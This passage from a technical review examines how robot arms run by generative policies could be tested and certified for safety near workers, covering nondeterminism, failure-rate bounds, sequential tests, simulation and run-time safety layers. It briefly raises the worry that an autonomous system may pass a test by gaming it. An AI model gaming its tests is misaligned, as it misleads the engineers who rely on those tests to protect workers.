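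Testers have already had trouble reproducing results. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes simulated tests of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in which many failures were not fully reproducible even with identical settings, partly because Apollo itself is non-deterministic. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati of the test-equipment maker Keysight says the same prompt often gives him different outputs, which he considers unacceptable in safety-critical uses. He attributes the variation to the AI learning, but it also occurs in models with frozen weights.

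Stopping times vary slightly too, but the integrator can add a margin that covers the slowest stop. A margin doesn't work for a policy that sometimes passes the parts bin on the left and sometimes on the right, because no sensible margin around the left-hand route covers the right-hand one.

### "Never" becomes "rarely enough"

The specification of a scripted arm can require that the gripper never cross the middle of the bench while the worker is at the fixture. Nobody can expect a sampled policy to meet that requirement by itself, so its specification has to require that the probability of a crossing stay below a limit that somebody has to choose.

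Machinery engineers already accept small probabilities of failure. PL d permits just under one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a policy making 50 handovers an hour had to be as reliable, it could cross at the wrong moment only once in 50 million handovers. But the PL d limit applies to the protective stop, and the ordinary task program has no such limit. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the scale and randomness of machine-learning models make it hard even to say what risk is tolerable, because engineers can't quantify the models' novel failures as they do the failures of control equipment.

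There is a complication here that has little to do with sampling. The three per cent describes one situation, while the worker's risk is an average over all the situations that come up in a shift:

P(crossing) = Σ P(o) × P(crossing | o)

Here o is what the robot observes. The second factor can be anything from 0 to 1 if the policy is sampled, but only 0 or 1 in each situation if it is deterministic. The first factor is present in both cases. If the arm computes its movements from camera images and nobody can list the images, even a deterministic policy needs an acceptable probability in its specification, because the variety of the work creates this need as much as random draws do.

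### A failure rate with nothing broken

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software. *AI at work* (2021) explains that both machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, derive from it. According to the entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents can remove such a failure.

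The PFH leaves out systematic failures. A note in the standard, quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, explains that engineers cannot predict their rate accurately. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committees also reasoned that a design change would fix such a failure permanently. Software doesn't wear out, so the committees classed all its failures as systematic.

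An early crossing by the bench arm fits neither category well. No part has worn out, so it is not a hardware failure. Like a systematic failure, it needs a design change to remove it, such as retraining the policy. But a systematic failure should occur with probability 1 whenever its conditions are met, according to a note from the ISO reliability report TR 12489 reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, and this one occurs in three per cent of cases. The crossing does fit that definition if the random start counts as one of the conditions, since the same start and image always produce the same crossing, but this helps only if the software records the start or lets somebody choose it. The ISO report also counts human slips caused by tiredness or inattention as random failures, and a sampled crossing resembles such a slip more than it resembles a worn relay.

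Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating such failures as random. Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. In their view, AI software itself causes random dangerous failures, so it should use up part of the failure probability the standard allows. They illustrate this with a toy classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. At SIL 1, a safety function that is rarely needed may fail in at most one demand out of ten. They assign half of this 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm. Of the algorithm's 0.05, they set aside 0.025 for objects that fall on the wrong side of the threshold and 0.025 for errors in estimating the mean and spread from a limited sample. If the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two centimetres, the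 threshold must be at least 3.9 centimetres from the mean.

However, this classifier doesn't sample when it runs, so the same measurement always gets the same answer. The randomness comes from which objects appear and which examples were in the training data. The argument for a failure rate therefore applies to any learned component, generative or not.

Khlaaf takes the opposite view, arguing that software failures are systematic and that methods designed for random hardware failures won't uncover the design problems that cause them. Suppose the arm crosses too early once in 10,000 handovers, always when the worker is wearing a reflective glove. The rate is accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone wearing that glove is in danger at every handover. Braband and Schäbe would not be satisfied with the rate alone either, because they want the assessor to analyse the model and check that the data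 represent real use. For a sampled policy, an assessor needs both a failure rate for the draws within each situation and a search for the situations in which that rate is high.

### No line of code to correct

When a scripted arm crosses too early, an engineer can find the wrong position or missing wait in the program, identify the requirement it violates, correct the error and repeat the tests for that requirement. Certification depends on being able to do this. In *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) name the traceability of every engineering decision to a responsible person as a founding principle. They write about engineers who use generative AI as a development tool, but the principle is equally hard to apply to a robot that runs on a generative model.

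With a diffusion policy, there may be no requirement to trace the fault to. The demonstrators moved the gripper, and nobody wrote down where it should be after two seconds. Khlaaf points out that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The movement results from millions of weights, and an engineer can't expect to find one that means "wait for the worker". "You can't go inside them and inspect," the robotics researcher Ransalu Senanayake told Semiconductor Engineering. The usual remedy is to add demonstrations and retrain, which may alter movements that were fine before.

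An engineer can at least read the robot programs that a language-model planner writes, but the planner may write a new one for every instruction. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) quotes the safety specialist Peter Bernard Ladkin, who counts more than 50 documentation requirements for code under Part 3 of IEC 61508. Ladkin writes that a language model might claim to have fulfilled them all, but that no human would take the claim seriously. These requirements apply to a generated program only if it is safety-related, which not every pick-and-place routine is.

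Randomness is a small part of the problem. It makes a failure hard to reproduce, but logging the camera images and random starts solves this. An engineer can then reproduce the crossing but may still not know why the policy makes it.

### The worker reacts

A requirement that the arm not hit anybody covers both the arm and the worker, so testers have to examine them as one system, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) observes. People are non-deterministic too. Askarpour's *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) reviews attempts to model them, including lists of typical errors such as skipping a step, repeating it or doing it too late. Data on how often people make these errors are scarce. Phone and camera records may show somebody crossing a small workspace, but they are too coarse to show a person handing an object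 to a gripper.

Suppose a handover has six moments at which the worker can either continue or pause. With a scripted arm, the handover can go 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the arm can also continue or pause at each moment, it can go 4⁶ = 4,096 ways. The choices also influence each other. For example, the arm pauses, the worker takes this as an invitation and leans in, and the next camera image shows the worker leaning, a pose that may be rare in the training data.

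Habit adds to the danger. If the arm passes on the left in 9,999 of 10,000 handovers, a worker who does 400 handovers a shift sees the other route about once every five working weeks, long after they have stopped watching for it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes predictable motion as central to making people feel safe around a robot, and treats whether large robot models can produce it as an open question. Only experiments with people could establish how often such a surprise would end in contact.

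Speed and separation monitoring avoids the whole problem of predicting the worker, because its worst-case formula needs no data on hesitation.

### The same policy with its noise fixed

Part of the difficulty disappears if an engineer removes the randomness. The software can store one set of starting noise, reuse it for every movement and always do its arithmetic in the same order. Replay and regression tests then work. The engineer can run 10,000 recorded images through the old and new versions of the policy, and any difference in the output comes from the update. One run is enough to show what the policy does with a given recorded image.

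The crossings don't disappear, however. If, in every situation, three per cent of random starts cause a crossing, then a single start picked at random will on average cause a crossing in three per cent of situations. Each of these crossings is now an ordinary systematic failure. The integrator learns no more from running the same situation 20 times than from running it once, so they have to vary it, and there are far too many variations to try. Engineers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that nobody can define simple coverage criteria for such vehicles, that manufacturers often quote simulated miles instead, and that random testing can't supply sufficient evidence however many miles it covers.

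A fixed start can even make the tests less informative. If the arm has an independent three per cent chance of crossing too early in each of 20 different test situations, about 54 per cent of all possible starts will pass every one. An engineer who tries one start after another until the results are clean has about a four in five chance of succeeding within two attempts, and the arm will still cross too early in three per cent of the situations outside the test. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a blog post about self-driving cars, raises the more general worry that a vehicle may pass a test by luck or by gaming it. Patil and colleagues, who deliberately search for good starts, warn that trying more of them risks finding one that doesn't carry over to new situations, so they evaluate the best one on situations they kept out of the search.

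Holding the noise fixed doesn't supply the missing specification either. Sinha and colleagues discuss hazards that depend on what things mean, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and consider it infeasible to list them all. At the bench, an arm with a deterministic policy might present a housing with its sharp edge towards the worker's palm, or let go while the worker is turning to answer a colleague, as easily as an arm with a random one.

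### A random controller that passes

A controller can be random but small. Two trays of housings stand on the bench, and sometimes the worker and the arm reach for the same one. The arm then draws back, waits a second, and picks a tray at random. It has only two movements, both written by a person, and the integrator can time the stops and measure the contact forces for each. If both movements pass, the random choice between them doesn't affect safety.

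We can also calculate how likely a long run of clashes is. If the worker can't foresee the toss, the arm has a probability of ½ of picking the other tray, whichever one the worker picks. The chance of ten more clashes in a row is therefore (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This holds for every such worker and needs no data on human behaviour. A deterministic arm that alternated between the trays could do worse, because a worker who alternated in step would clash with it every time.

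A stochastic system can therefore be quite easy to verify. Model checkers also handle larger examples, such as Gleirscher and Calinescu's work-cell controller, whose model includes an operator who behaves at random. The coin-tossing controller is easy to verify because it has a short list of possible actions with known probabilities. A diffusion policy has no such list. Braband and Schäbe call their own classifier academic because they assume that they know the true form of the distributions. They challenge other researchers to make a safety argument for a system that sorts points on a flat surface into two classes when nobody knows how the points arise. They consider even this two-dimensional problem unsolved, and a small camera image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

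### How much of the trouble is randomness?

| | Large policy, fresh noise | Large policy, stored noise | Coin-tossing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run settles a recorded situation | No | Yes | No, but only two outcomes are possible |
| Replaying old inputs shows what an update changed | Only statistically | Yes | Yes, with the tosses recorded |
| Tests can cover every kind of situation | No | No | Yes |
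| Written requirements cover each movement | No | No | Yes |
| Engineers can trace a fault to the design | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

Storing the noise makes tests that depend on repetition possible again. The remaining difficulties arise because the model is large, its weights are hard to interpret and the task is open-ended.

Some steps of the conventional route still work in all three cases. Timing a protective stop tests the brakes and the stop circuit, and the PFH calculation concerns relays and contactors, so neither depends on how the robot's movement was generated, as long as the policy plays no part in the stop. Steps that start from a known path fail, such as listing the hazards of the task and choosing where to measure contact. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. They judged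 that certifying the driving algorithms remained a significant challenge, but that engineers could design the system around those algorithms so that existing software-safety methods would apply.

The case for blaming randomness is stronger than the one the review presents. Engineers can't always hold the noise constant, because a planner may run on a shared server that somebody else controls, and a designer may want the policy to sample so that it can choose between routes. Rare draws also add up. If 1,000 arms each make 400 handovers a shift, a draw with a one-in-a-million chance per handover will turn up about every two or three shifts. It can happen to an arm that has passed all its tests, in a situation it handled well the day before. Unless the software logged the random seed, investigators may find nothing wrong. The standards also have no category for software that has a failure rate.

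The case for blaming size and opacity is stronger, because deterministic neural networks have met the same resistance. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), Part 3 of IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, the level that the bench arm's safety functions need, because AI may compromise correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictability and testability. Sampling mainly affects the last two. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, as a warning about AI that corrects faults in a control system while it is running. In the July 2025 message that Chambers quotes, Ladkin reports that nobody he knows who is working on the next edition can see how a deep neural network could meet Part 3's requirements. His objection includes deep networks that never sample.

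On this evidence, Khan and colleagues are right that randomness complicates verification, but it is a minor reason why nobody has certified such a robot. Removing it makes tests repeatable and the log useful again, but engineers still can't say what the arm will do in an untested situation. Randomness matters more for the person at the bench, because a worker who is used to one route can be hurt when the arm suddenly switches to another, even if each route would be safe for someone who expected it.

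## How many tests would show that such a robot is safe enough?

Once a specification limits how often a sampled policy may cross the bench too early, testers have to show that the policy stays within that limit. The simplest evidence is a series of tests in which the robot never crosses too early.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose every handover has the same probability p of an early crossing, independently of the others. The probability of n handovers without a crossing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this falls to 5 per cent, a policy that fails at rate p or more would rarely produce such a clean run, and testers can rule out those rates with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives the zero-failure bound:

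n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Handovers, all clean | Failure rate is below | Bench time at 50 handovers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 36 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 6 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 60 hours |

For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

If a single crossing occurs in the 299 handovers, the policy fails the test. Testers can choose a plan that tolerates one crossing, but they must do so before they start, and the plan needs 473 handovers to support the same 1 per cent limit. The policy must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a real failure rate of 0.5 per cent meets the requirement, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 handovers without a crossing.

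The formula is the same whether a crossing comes from the policy's random noise or from an unusual camera image. A deterministic policy therefore needs just as many trials, provided testers draw the situations at random from real use.

The trials have to be independent, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot trials can share a set-up, an operator or a stretch of continuous running. In the extreme case, where all the trials on a given day have the same outcome, 300 handovers spread over thirty days count as only thirty, and the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

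Sixty hours of bench time is feasible. But at a rate of 0.1 per cent, an arm that makes 400 handovers a shift could still have a crossing every two or three shifts. A factory could accept that if each crossing only triggered a protective stop, but not if each one injured somebody.

### One failure in a million hours

A safety function at PL d may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. Supporting that rate from test runs alone would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years, of operation without a failure. A hundred arms running day and night would need nearly three and a half years.

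The PFH requirement applies only to the safety function, so the generative model doesn't always have to meet it. If a laser scanner and a pair of relays stop the arm, the policy needs no PFH. A motion predictor would need one if, for example, its output alone determined whether the arm brakes for the worker. Nobody publishes failure rates for the parts of a neural network, so the PFH would have to come from testing.

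The argument that such testing is infeasible predates generative robots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They had deterministic software in mind, so the argument applies equally to a policy made deterministic by storing its noise.

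Debugging does not remove the need for long tests. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed bugs. By extending this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how confident someone with no prior opinion of a system should be after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An assessor who wants to claim more needs strong reasons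 to trust the system before the test begins. Mechanical engineers often get such reasons from safety margins, since a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry five. With software, success in a hard case usually doesn't guarantee success in an easier one.

Using a second model to check the first doesn't solve the problem either, because their failures wouldn't be independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two models trained on the same demonstrations would probably both have trouble with a worker's reflective glove. So if each model overlooked the worker once in a thousand approaches, we couldn't multiply the two rates and conclude that both would overlook the worker on the same approach only once in a million.

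According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for, so there is no universal limit. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other writers had attributed fixed numerical limits to them.

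### Ten to sixty trials

Robotics researchers run far fewer tests than the table calls for. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene after every trial and large policies run slowly. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 papers that report tests on a real robot, 19 never state how many trials they ran. Among those that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 26 per cent.

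Such small numbers can mislead even when researchers only want to know which policy works better. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, criticise papers that report a success rate with little statistical analysis or information on the number of runs. In their own experiment, two robot arms flipped and served a pancake. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent), yet they calculated an 11 per cent probability that the second policy was actually better. They also recorded collisions. The first policy had none, but by the zero-failure bound, 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

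In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) warn against "reporting statistical noise as genuine improvement". Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI*.

### Tasks completed unsafely

A high success rate, however well measured, doesn't mean that the robot worked safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language-action policies on existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks or their success criteria. Software then checked each recorded run against up to eight rules. For example, contact forces had to stay below 200 newtons, objects that weren't part of the task could not move more than 5 millimetres, and the robot could not tilt an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. A rule applied only if the task could be done without breaking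 it, so a robot could tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

Eighteen policies ran 800 times each on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs but broke a rule in 18 to 28 per cent of all runs. Nine policies, including three from the first group, ran 900 times each on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, where 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke a rule. Five of the kitchen policies ran on the same series of scenes. Their success rates ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, but their share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52 per cent, so choosing the most successful one would have gained almost nothing in safety.

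These figures are not injury rates, because the simulated scenes contain no people and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as unsafe. Fan and colleagues used the 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066 as a stand-in, and the simulator calculates brief impacts inaccurately. On one task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be at fault. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of 6 to 34 per cent.

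Developers can narrow the gap. Fan and colleagues trained one policy further on pairs of successful runs, teaching it to prefer the safe run in each pair. Its share of safe runs rose from 85 to 91 per cent on average, and its success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

### Stopping early

If one policy is clearly worse than another after 20 trials, running 100 is a waste. But if engineers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, they are more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. For an ordinary test with a 5 per cent chance of this error, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the chance to about 14 per cent.

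Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. In STEP, a sequential test that Snyder and colleagues published in 2025, engineers choose an error limit and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, a precomputed rule determines whether they continue or declare a winner. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the probability of declaring it better stays within the error limit, whatever the true success rates. If the evidence is still too weak when the trials run out, they declare no winner. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests.

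*Beyond Binary Success* introduces N-SCORE, which also accepts partial scores, such as 0.9 for a task that the robot almost finished. The test is anytime-valid, meaning that testers may stop whenever they like. It works like a series of bets. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it on the new policy scoring higher in the next pair of trials. If the stake is half the capital, the capital grows by a factor of 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the other policy does. If the new policy is no better, the bets do not favour the tester, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers who stop at 20 will therefore wrongly conclude that such a policy is better at most 5 per cent of the time. Eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. Snyder and colleagues report that N-SCORE needs up to 70 per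 cent fewer trials than tests of fixed size.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to ranking several policies, with up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods. Testers can use a simulator to guess the ranking in advance. A bad guess means more trials are needed, but it does not raise the probability of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit.

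These methods save trials when the difference between policies shows up quickly, but rare injuries take many trials to appear. Suppose one policy injures somebody in one of every 1,000 handovers and another in one of every 10,000. Fifty trials of each will usually produce no injuries, so the comparison will depend only on how well the policies do the task.

A bet also shows why a sequential test for rare failures can reject a bad policy sooner but can't approve a good one any faster. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, the tester stakes all their capital on each handover being clean. At fair odds, each clean handover multiplies the capital by 1/0.99, and one failure wipes it out. The capital reaches 20 times its starting value after 299 clean handovers, which is the number the zero-failure bound requires.

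### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are easy to run, but a policy may behave differently in a simulator than on a real robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. That simulator underestimated the policy's success rate. A simulator that overestimated it by as much could hide most of a policy's failures.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real scene in the simulator and compares the two results:

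estimate = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

If a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the real arm does 8 percentage points worse than the simulator in 50 paired scenes, SureSim estimates the real success rate at 82 per cent. It also calculates an interval that contains the policy's true average performance with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that testers draw the scenes independently from the conditions in which the robot will work. In tests on a diffusion policy and a VLA, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, but there was no reduction when the simulator differed too much from reality.

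The correction helps less with rare injuries because it is still estimated from the real trials. Suppose the simulator and the real arm agree in all 30 paired scenes. By the zero-failure bound, they could still disagree in up to 9.5 per cent of scenes, however many more handovers are simulated. Those scenes could include some where the simulated worker is unharmed and the real one is hurt.

### Searching for rare failures

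Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) examined a mobile robot of the kind that delivers parts in a car factory. Its controller predicts where a nearby worker will walk, and in some versions a laser scanner can stop the robot as a backup. The researchers connected the control code to a simulator and trained a virtual worker by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The more dangerous the situation, the higher the reward. They did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into it from behind.

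The virtual worker found more collisions than random walking did in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one of them, it had learned to approach through a gap between the scanner's fields. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types, but with the scanner switched on, no method found all nine from any one starting position. An early version of the reward added up the danger over the whole run, so the virtual worker could score by lingering near the moving robot instead of colliding with it. Counting only the most dangerous moment worked better.

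The method assumes that the robot reacts the same way whenever the worker walks the same path. A policy that draws fresh noise breaks this assumption, so testers would have to repeat each path many times or let the search choose the policy's starting noise as well.

Another approach is to list the dangerous behaviours before simulating them. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, modelled a workstation where a worker fetches parts, places them in front of a robot and presses buttons. Software then extracted from the model all 22 sequences of up to ten steps that could bring the worker close to a running robot. In one, the worker starts the robot with its scanner overridden, fetches a part and puts it down in front of the moving arm. The researchers then simulated each sequence, using the robot's actual stopping time, to find out how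 dangerous it was. Listing the sequences first found significantly more hazards than simulation alone. The method works because that robot has only three modes: idle, working and working with the scanner overridden. For the bench arm, testers could reuse the list of things a worker might do, but nobody can write a matching list of what a diffusion policy might do.

A search can prove that a failure exists, but if it finds none, testers still don't know the failure rate. If it finds one, they can estimate how much that failure adds to the overall rate, provided they know how often the situation occurs. Suppose the worker wears a reflective glove in one real handover out of 1,000. Testers put the glove in half of the simulated handovers and find that the arm crosses early in 20 per cent of those. The glove then adds 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02 per cent, to the overall rate. Engineers have used this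 technique, called importance sampling, for self-driving cars. Badithela and colleagues caution that the result can be biased, because the real mix of situations is hard to model. In this example, someone would have to measure how often workers wear reflective gloves in the factory.

### Generative models as test tools

Generative models can also supply the tests. Diffusion models of human motion, like those Khan and colleagues describe, could produce thousands of near misses in which a simulated worker hesitates, stumbles or reaches for the housing too soon. Video world models generate the camera images that would follow from a robot's commands. Badithela and colleagues note that testers can set up a scene in such a model from a text or image prompt, which is quicker than building it in a conventional simulator. But these models sometimes hallucinate, and simulating physics accurately remains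 a major challenge.

A world model used to simulate tests needs validation itself. Littlewood and Strigini predicted in 2011 that as computers made very long simulated tests practical, the remaining doubt would shift to the test equipment and to the method for deciding whether each test was passed. A world model trained on ordinary handovers has few examples of trapped fingers to learn from, so it may show a finger slipping free where a real one would be crushed. If testers also use a vision-language model to judge the results, they have to validate that too. In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues considered automatic judges promising but not yet reliable for physical robots.

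The objection is weaker when the tool only suggests what to test. If a generated near miss makes the bench arm cross early, an engineer can recreate the scene with a dummy hand, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. A pass in a generated scene is much weaker evidence, because the scene may omit whatever makes the real situation dangerous. AnyRank and SureSim account for this by using real trials to protect their results from errors in the simulator.

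### When old tests stop counting

Every bound in this section assumes that the tests resemble the robot's real use, and a new site can break that assumption without anybody noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, they repeated the test from the same starting positions, and the policy failed in all eight runs. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures would have been about one in 4,400.

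Some evidence can carry over if the new site differs only in how often each situation occurs. If no situation is more than twice as frequent there, the failure rate can at most double, so 2,995 clean handovers at the old bench still support a limit of 0.2 per cent. This limit doesn't cover situations that never arose at the old bench. A new task consists largely of such situations, because its parts and movements are new to the arm.

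New weights are a harder case because the old tests were run on a different policy. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. A good record with earlier versions helps a little. If n versions from the same development process have all met the target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next version will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 per cent after eight good versions.

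Testers have to repeat most of the work after each update, whatever the law requires. They could check each new version against a limit of 0.1 per cent in 60 hours of bench testing, perhaps once a month. They could not repeat a test of 3 million hours, so a developer who uses the model for a safety function at PL d would need other evidence for every new set of weights.

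## Can a conventional safety layer make the model's randomness harmless?

A developer can avoid repeating millions of hours of tests for every new set of weights by keeping the model out of the safety function. In the most common proposal, the generative model suggests actions, and a simpler layer passes on each action, changes it or stops the arm. Engineers then assess only that layer against a performance level.

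### Why the distribution drops out

Let s describe the positions and speeds of the arm and the worker, and let S be a set of states that engineers have shown to be safe. The policy proposes an action a, the layer F turns it into F(s, a), and the arm carries that out while the worker makes some movement w. The layer works if

f(s, F(s, a), w) ∈ S for every s in S, every a, and every w in W

Here f gives the next state, and W contains the movements that the engineers allow for in a worker. An arm that starts in S stays in S, because each step ends in a state where the same condition applies again. The probability of leaving S in any one step is

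Σ p(a) × P(leaving S | a) = Σ p(a) × 0 = 0

whatever the probabilities p(a) are. The bench policy could propose an early crossing in three per cent of handovers or in all of them, and the proof would be the same. New weights change p(a) and nothing else.

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and they have also used it with human operators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled its wings level and pulled it up. The system's designers had to model the aircraft but not the pilot.

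They also had to choose the safe set, S, carefully. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. S may contain only states from which the layer can still prevent the harm, and identifying those states requires an accurate model of the machine. If the real machine differs enough from the model, the guarantee no longer holds. At the bench, a housing heavier than the one used in the braking tests could be enough to invalidate it.

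### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow but proven correct. A small verified program stops the fast sorter from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast sorter is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast sorter does.

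Often nobody can tell whether a robot's command is the right one. It is easier to check whether the command would leave the robot in a state that a simple, verified controller can handle, so a Simplex monitor checks that instead. If it wouldn't, the simple controller takes over, and it doesn't have to be any good at the task. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. The large model supplies the capability, but it has authority over the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold.

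Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) already has this structure. The laser scanner and safety controller are the monitor, and the brakes are the fallback. The formula for the protective distance has no term for the task program, so it applies to a diffusion policy just as it does to a scripted swing. Its W already includes a person who starts walking towards the arm at any moment. The layer therefore makes the policy's randomness harmless with respect to collisions with a moving arm, and an integrator can buy its parts with certified ratings. The drawback, as before, is that the arm stands still during every handover.

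Power and force limiting (PFL) allows the arm to move at close range, but it depends more on what the policy does. Integrators set its speed limits based on where the arm's path could trap or strike somebody, and a sampled policy has no fixed path. The integrator therefore has to assume the worst contact everywhere, or confine the arm with safety-rated limits on its working space. For the 12-kilogram arm described earlier, that means moving at the 0.58 metres per second allowed for contact with the chest, even when only a hand is nearby, and staying out of any space where it could hit a face. Even then, the contact could exceed the pressure limit if the policy makes the arm move a housing with its sharp edge first.

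When the fallback in a Simplex design is more elaborate than a brake, the complex controller may operate only in the region from which engineers have certified that the fallback can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge that region by letting the software choose among several fallback controllers as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a controller trained by imitation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use, so a robot that does many different tasks may need many rules.

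### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the switch with a gradual limit. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The layer permits only actions for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the edge. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Among the permitted actions, the layer selects the one closest to the policy's proposal.

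Suppose the gripper moves in a straight line towards the worker and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. The margin is h = d − 0.2, where d is the distance between them in metres. When the gripper approaches at speed v and the worker at speed w, the margin shrinks at v + w, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh − w. With α set to 2 per second, the limits on v are as follows.

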